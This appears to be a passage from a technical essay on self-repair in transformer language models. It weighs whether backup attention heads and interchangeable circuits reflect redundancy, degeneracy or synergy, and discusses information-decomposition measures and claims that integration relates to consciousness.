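Several of the heads that respond to ablation clearly have other functions too. Head 10.7 suppresses copied tokens on all kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda saw that backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, and most backup heads also help to continue repeated random sequences.

Name movers and their backups both help with repeated sequences, but this doesn't establish degeneracy, because two parts that share several jobs may still be copies. Evidence of degeneracy would be a kind of text on which a name mover and its backup do different things when given the same input. The evidence so far is mixed. Head 10.10 began to act like a name mover after further training, which suggests that it was already nearly a copy, whereas head 11.9 differs from a name mover in copying both names equally.

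A better example of degeneracy comes from an earlier stage of the same circuit. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads are structurally different, but both detect the repeated "John", and Aghilar and colleagues measured substantial overlap between one head of each kind. On other text, however, an induction head predicts the next word of a repeated sequence, which a duplicate-token head doesn't do.

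Ablating the induction heads still removed about half of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, so the duplicate-token heads can't fully replace them. This result is compatible with degeneracy, because a part may be able to do a job under some conditions without being able to take it over after a particular kind of damage. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns that when an animal fails to compensate for a missing gene, biologists often wrongly conclude that no other part could have done the gene's job.

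### How widely the response spreads

Early evidence suggested that the response to ablation was narrow. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, usually only one later attention layer contributed more, although many MLP layers also responded.

In the MLP layer that Rushing and Nanda examined, a few neurons, which differed from token to token, did much of the repair. Many of the layer's neurons changed slightly, but these changes mostly cancelled out. They should have added up to a large change if distributed robustness explained the repair.

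In the Pythia experiments, the positive response did not spread across a consistently larger share of attention heads as models grew. The heads that supplied 90% of it made up about 2.4% of the total in both the 410-million-parameter model (9 of 384) and the 12-billion-parameter model (34 of 1,440). In models between these sizes, the share ranged from under 1% to almost 4%, with no steady trend.

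Repair also depends on which part is missing. Félix and Wagner, in *Robustness and evolution*, advise biologists to specify which disturbances a trait can survive, and the same advice applies to transformers. The backup heads of GPT-2 small responded to the loss of the name movers but not to the loss of random heads that mattered equally. This is evidence against a general reserve that absorbs any damage, but not against distributed robustness, because a yeast cell also reroutes its chemicals differently depending on which enzyme is missing.

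The response to ablation varies too much to come from a fixed set of spares, and it is too concentrated for the function to be spread across every part. Degeneracy fits better than either extreme, although the release of suppression and rescaling by the final normalisation don't fit it well.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

If many combinations of parts can support a function, researchers looking for its circuit should find different circuits on different attempts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tests whether such differences mean that a model uses different mechanisms.

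The researchers used a simple copying task. The model sees five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers drew words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control mixture, and took three samples for each condition. In each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran an algorithm that removes connections between components one by one as long as the output hardly changes. The remaining connections form a circuit, and the runs produced 75 circuits in total.

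The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared only 39%. Circuits for rare words tended to be larger in all but the smallest model. A researcher comparing one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily have concluded that the model handles them differently.

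Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections common to all five conditions, which had an accuracy of only about 12% in the largest model. They then added the connections specific to one band and measured the improvement on every band. In that model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the connections' own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the other bands gained 97% as much. In the other models, they gained between 81% and 96% as much. Adding an equal number of random connections improved accuracy by only one to three points.

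Two further tests gave similar results. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with one from a run on words from another band, the model predicted that run's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs used the same band.

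The method can detect a real difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models relied on attention heads for copying and on MLP layers for the table. In these six models, the components specific to either copying or table lookup did not help with the other.

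The circuits from the main experiment aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rare words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the asymmetry mostly reversed, but the circuits again transferred well between frequency bands.

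### What interchangeable circuits show about compensation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that two searches of the same model produce different circuits that work equally well. They distinguish this from the hydra effect, in which a component changes its contribution after an ablation. The difference between the circuits could lie in the search rather than the model. When either of two connections would suffice, the algorithm has to keep one and drop the other, and a small difference in the words can determine which. In the largest model, even the circuits from three searches on words from the same band shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, but circuits found on one sample worked just as well on another.

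The researchers name three possible sources of such variation:

- The algorithm may be unstable.
- Several minimal circuits may reproduce the behaviour equally well.
- The model may contain several independent pathways for the task, which they call model-level degeneracy.

They have direct evidence for an unstable algorithm and for several minimal circuits. Their results are also consistent with independent pathways, but they would need targeted ablations of several circuits to confirm these.

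One of their checks counts against completely separate pathways. When they removed a circuit's connections and kept all the others, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. A model with two complete circuits, like the one Wang and colleagues imagined, should still have done the task with the second. The alternative circuits seem to differ in some connections but share others that the model needs.

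The shared core contains an unusually large number of previous-token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads, which together carry out the copying. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the core included every induction head. Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of self-repair in these kinds of head. So the model may have a few essential parts for a task and many interchangeable connections around them. This looks more like a set of modules with overlapping support than a function spread evenly through the network.

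The result is weaker evidence for degeneracy in the biological sense. Paclet and Duprat's test requires the alternatives to behave differently in some other condition, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that circuits from different bands compute different things. This is closer to what we would expect from redundancy.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover when the damage is in the input text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then replaced some of the numbers in new sequences. The models often predicted the correct next number, although they had never seen corrupted sequences in training. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also answered many questions correctly after the researchers deleted, replaced or misspelled words.

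If this recovery depended on specialised repair heads, disabling them should prevent it. Garg and Beck tried this in a small model with ten attention layers and no MLP layers. In one layer at a time, they made four, six or all eight heads spread their attention evenly over the current and earlier positions. The table gives the model's accuracy on sequences in which some numbers had been set to zero, averaged over the ten layers:

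| Numbers corrupted | No heads ablated | All eight heads in one layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

The ablations made almost no difference. Garg and Beck infer that recovery relies on information accumulated in the residual stream rather than on a single specialised head. The results of replacing the corrupted run's internal states with those of a clean run support this. In the first layer, replacing the states at corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as replacing those at uncorrupted positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and by the last layers nearly all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

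This is still limited evidence for distributed function. The ablated heads could no longer choose where to attend, but they still passed on an average of what they read. An average over ten layers could also hide one layer that matters a lot. Other layers may have compensated for the ablated one, which would be ordinary self-repair. The inputs are also highly redundant, so a model can recover from corrupted text even if it has no spare parts. In a sequence that rises by two each time, a few intact numbers are enough to work out the rule, and the experimenters never corrupted the last number. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted text as related to self-repair but separate from it, and they didn't ablate heads in any of the pretrained models.

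### Merging parts into larger units

A defender of modularity can accept that name movers and backup heads interact but argue that researchers have drawn the module boundaries in the wrong place. The three name movers and eight backup heads might together form one name-copying module, much as two interdependent pumps in a cellar form one drainage system that is independent of the heating.

This suggestion is reasonable. Biologists and engineers often describe systems this way, and the strong interaction that Gong and colleagues measured between the two groups supports it. But if the eleven heads formed a separable unit, removing all of them should cause little change in the rest of the model.

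Treating the name movers and backup heads as one unit captures only some of the compensation in Gong and colleagues' figures. The name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference and the backup heads 0.57, for a total of 3.09. Ablating all eleven heads lowered the logit difference by only 1.30, so the rest of the model restored the other 1.79, or 58% of the unit's contribution. When only the name movers were ablated, 89% of their contribution was restored. Rescaling by the final normalisation may account for some of the restoration that remains after merging the two groups.

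The two negative name movers also respond to the name movers, but that is a weak reason to add them to the same unit. One of them, head 10.7, does the same job on all kinds of text. By the same reasoning, it would also belong with the components that predict "love" after "All's fair in love and". Merging every group that shares a member would soon combine parts with little else in common.

Wang and colleagues' search for damaging combinations of heads leads to a similar problem. Each set they list mixes heads from at least three classes, so a unit large enough to contain a whole set would span several stages of the circuit. Undiscovered modules may explain part of this mixing, so the sets don't rule out smaller units.

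Merging components into larger units always yields a modular description if it goes far enough, because a single unit containing the whole transformer has nothing left to interact with. The same is true of a network with random weights, so the existence of some modular grouping is not evidence about what a transformer has learned. Calling a transformer modular is informative only if the units are much smaller than the model and the components within each unit interact much more strongly with each other than with those in other units, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

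A coarse description can also make a unit look more self-sufficient than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their shared core with only the connections that their algorithm had selected, the largest model's accuracy was about 12%. It rose to about 97% when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. The gain therefore depended on connections that the algorithm had not identified.

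Merging components into one unit works better when researchers define the unit by what it passes to the rest of the model. The four S-inhibition heads, for example, pass on a position signal and a name signal with nearly additive effects, so Wang and colleagues could predict the effect of reversing either signal without describing each head's share of it. In this case, treating the heads as one unit makes the model easier to explain and gives testable predictions.

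Researchers could test the proposed name-copying unit in a similar way on repeated random sequences, which most of its heads also help to continue. If the heads compensated for one another there too, and the rest of the model responded little, that would be good evidence that they form a real unit. If a different set of heads compensated, the grouping of these eleven would reflect the indirect-object task more than the structure of GPT-2 small.

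## Redundancy, synergy and claims about integration

Self-repair shows that parts of a transformer respond to one another, so one might call the model integrated. Some theories tie integration to consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* describes one that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. The theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information that requires integration, and a quantity called phi measures this information.

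Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that people use "integration" for both redundancy, where several parts hold the same information, and synergy, where parts jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Self-repair is easiest to explain by redundancy, which may involve no synergy.

### Two examples with bits

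Suppose two parts, A and B, together determine an answer. In the first example, A is a coin toss, B is a copy of A, and the answer is the same bit. In the second, A and B are separate coin tosses, and the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Information about the answer | Two copies | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| From A alone | 1 bit | 0 |
| From B alone | 1 bit | 0 |
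| From A and B together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Partial information decomposition, the framework Riedl and Rosas recommend, splits the information in the last row into four amounts:

$$I(A,B;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_A + \text{Un}_B + \text{Syn},$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\text{Red}$ is what both parts provide separately, $\text{Un}_A$ and $\text{Un}_B$ are what only one of them provides, and $\text{Syn}$ is what they provide only together. A alone provides $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_A$, and B alone provides $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_B$. As long as no amount is negative, the copies have one bit of redundancy and nothing else, and the exclusive-or has one bit of synergy and nothing else. Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations for four unknowns and researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy.

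*Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (Varley, 2024) explains that an early version of phi is the information the whole system has about its own future, minus the sum of what each part has about its own future. Two copies of a bit that never changes score 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, so adding a spare copy lowers integration by this measure. Varley's example of a synergistic system has two bits that change at random but always keep the same exclusive-or. Neither bit predicts its own future, but the pair predicts one bit of its joint future, so the score is 1.

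Ablation also separates the two examples. Removing one copy loses nothing and removing both loses one bit, so the interaction effect is 1. In the exclusive-or, removing either part already loses the whole bit, so the interaction effect is −1. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses "synergy" for a positive interaction effect, the opposite sign from the exclusive-or. It ablated features three at a time in a model trained on single-cell data. Of 5,000 effects on other features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only seven were larger, so the paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But such a gate would also produce joint effects smaller than the sum, because removing any one of its inputs already closes it.

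### Degeneracy between copies and independent parts

Redundancy and synergy can also occur together. Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of degeneracy in 1999 that helps to explain how. For a system $X$ with $n$ parts and an output $O$, it is roughly

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle I(X_k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,I(X;O)\right],$$

where $\langle I(X_k;O)\rangle$ is the average information that passes from a subset of $k$ parts to the output when an experimenter adds random noise to that subset. The measure is high when small subsets already affect the output in many of the ways that the whole system can. If every part has its own separate effect, the information grows in proportion to the number of parts, and $D$ is zero. If all the parts have the same effect, a small subset does nearly as much as the whole system, but the whole system can't do much, so $D$ stays low.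 It is highest when parts overlap in their effects and can also act independently.

*Degeneracy* reports that complexity rose sharply whenever Tononi and his colleagues increased degeneracy in model neural networks. Complexity here is the average information a subset shares with the rest of the system, summed over subset sizes from one part to half the system. It was low both when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together.

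In one idealised system of ten parts, each part can hold one unit of information, and any five parts are independent of one another and determine the other five. Some error-correcting codes have this property.

| System | Information held | Parts that can fail without loss | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 10 units | 0 | 0 |
| Ten copies | 1 unit | 9 | 5 |
| Any five determine the rest | 5 units | 5 | 15 |

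The system of copies survives the most damage, but two halves of it can never share more than one unit of information. The third system survives the loss of half its parts and has three times the complexity. It also contains synergy, because five parts together determine a sixth, although any four of them provide no information about it.

Repair by components with different jobs would therefore be better evidence of integration than repair by spare copies. Compensation in transformers seems to lie between these two cases, but nobody seems to have calculated $D$ for the name movers and their backups.

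### Information decomposition of attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They had each model generate 100 tokens in reply to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to creative writing. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, giving 100 numbers per head for each prompt. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they did the same with experts, blocks that the model chooses between for each token.

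They then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads, which breaks down the information that the pair's values at one token give about its values at the next. They counted information as synergy only if the two heads held it jointly at both tokens, and as redundancy only if each head held it separately at both. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all the pairs that included it, ranked the heads on each measure, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy, counting from the lowest, would score 70.

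Heads in the middle layers scored highest, while those in the early and late layers were relatively redundant. The pattern was absent in untrained networks. In Pythia-1B, it was missing at the earliest training steps and emerged gradually, so it was learned. The strongest redundant links also formed more separate clusters than the strongest synergistic ones, which suggests that redundancy is associated with modular organisation.

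A difference between ranks has no absolute scale, so some heads will always rank higher for synergy than for redundancy, even in a model with very little synergy. The ranking is good evidence of where synergy is relatively high, but not of how much there is.

To test whether these heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated them one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' predictions more than ablating heads in random order. To compare synergistic heads with redundant ones, they instead added random noise to the parameters of selected heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, and least when they added it to the redundant heads. They show the sizes of these differences only in graphs.

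The researchers used reinforcement learning to train half of the heads in a small mathematics model. Accuracy improved more when they trained the more synergistic half than when they trained the more redundant half. The difference was about five standard deviations over five runs of each kind, but that figure depends on how consistent the runs were as well as on the size of the gain. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

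The damage tests don't isolate the effect of synergy, because synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers and so the comparisons also involve heads at different depths. Self-repair could also make redundant heads seem unimportant if later components compensate more for them than for synergistic heads. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups are all in the last three of twelve layers, where results from the other models suggest we should expect redundancy.

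### Problems with measuring pairs and triples

According to Riedl and Rosas, the study of heads defined redundancy by minimum mutual information, which takes the smaller of the amounts that the separate parts provide. Varley shows that this definition can yield synergy even when the parts do not interact. For example, two unconnected bits that each switch between 0 and 1 at every step together predict two bits of their future, while each alone predicts one. The method subtracts the amount provided by the more informative part and counts the remaining bit as synergy, just as it does for the bits that keep the same exclusive-or.

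Disconnecting two parts can even increase this kind of synergy. Varley shifted recordings from 1,000 pairs of brain regions in time, so that the regions' activity no longer varied together, and found that measured synergy often rose, with larger increases for pairs that had been more closely related. If the length of a head's output vector is fairly predictable from one token to the next, some of the synergy between heads could arise in the same way.

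Pairwise measures can also miss synergy. If an answer is the exclusive-or of three coin tosses, any two tosses reveal nothing about it, but all three determine it. Aghilar and colleagues prove that in this case standard pairwise scores either are zero or misleadingly spread the three-way effect over the pairs. A full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more parts because the number of separate amounts to measure grows so fast.

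Researchers can summarise larger groups by the balance of synergy and redundancy. But *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) notes that a shift towards synergy in this balance may reflect more synergy, less redundancy or both.

Bouchaffra's *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (2026) seems to contradict the idea of a synergistic core. He recorded where heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama attended most strongly on 500 mathematics problems. He then calculated an interaction term for triples of heads in the same layer, which is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy, and every value was negative. However, he examined only the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found relatively more redundancy in early layers.

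The negative values may also come from the small sample. With 500 examples, the measured information can't exceed the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.215, and almost every pair of heads in BERT has exactly this value. We would see this if each head's attention pattern were different on every example. Any head's pattern would then identify the example, and therefore every other head's pattern, even if the heads had nothing to do with each other. The value of −5.403 for one GPT-2 triple fits the same explanation, since one of its heads had less varied patterns. These results are therefore weak evidence of redundancy.

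### Synergy scores for backup heads

No study seems to have applied integrated information decomposition to backup heads. But Aghilar and colleagues give some of these heads synergy and redundancy scores in a larger version of their experiment, which covers 26 heads of GPT-2 small. They compare how much a head adds to the logit difference when the other 25 are ablated with how much it adds when some of them are intact. A head's synergy is its largest contribution in any combination minus its contribution alone, and its redundancy is its contribution alone minus its smallest contribution in any combination.

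| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | backup | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | backup | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 10.6 | backup | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.08 | 1.39 |
| 11.2 | backup | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | 3.07 | 0.73 |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | 2.70 | 0.42 |

Aghilar and colleagues label head 10.10 as a name mover, and they count 11.3 and 11.6 as backups, though neither was on the original list. All five original backups in the table have more synergy than redundancy, although the introduction describes backup heads as redundant.

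These scores don't show that the backups carry information jointly with the name movers. A perfect spare that depends on an S-inhibition head for the signal about which name to avoid would contribute nothing alone. It would contribute 1 with the S-inhibition head working and the name movers ablated, and nothing once the name movers work as well. Its synergy would therefore be 1 and its redundancy 0, even though it is only a spare. A high redundancy score also doesn't show that a head is a copy of another. Head 10.7 has a redundancy of 3.07 because it raises the logit difference by 1.05 when it works alone and lowers it by 2.02 in its worst combination.

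### What self-repair adds to a case for integration

Self-repair can help rule out one kind of non-integrated system, in which parts work separately and combine only at the output. The backup heads respond to the name movers, so they don't fit this description. Repair by heads with different jobs would be further evidence of integration, since degeneracy tends to go with complexity. Rescaling by the final normalisation adds very little evidence, because it needs no exchange between specialised components.

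Self-repair can't establish synergy, because one component can respond to the loss of another without the two jointly carrying any information. A backup that is inactive in the intact model carries no information about the answer there, so it contributes neither redundancy nor synergy until an experimenter removes the main component.

Surviving an ablation does not rule out synergy. Riedl and Rosas regard synergy as fragile because it can disappear when a single part fails. If the other parts kept their outputs fixed, an answer that survived the loss of one part could not have depended on information that part carried jointly with the others. But in self-repair the other parts change their outputs, so they may start to provide on their own what they previously provided only in combination with the lost part.

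A direct test would measure how much information the name movers and backup heads carry about the correct name, separately and together, while an experimenter weakens the name movers in steps. It would need large samples and more than one definition of redundancy. The results could show whether compensation is associated with synergy in the intact model, or whether the backups mainly repeat information the name movers already provide.

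Even a clear finding of synergy would not settle whether a language model is conscious. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare their synergistic heads with human brain regions that are especially vulnerable in loss of consciousness, but their conclusions about language models concern intelligence and performance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, integrated information theory requires physical integration, not just functional integration. Ablations and recordings of attention heads show how a model functions, so on that theory they could not establish that it is conscious.
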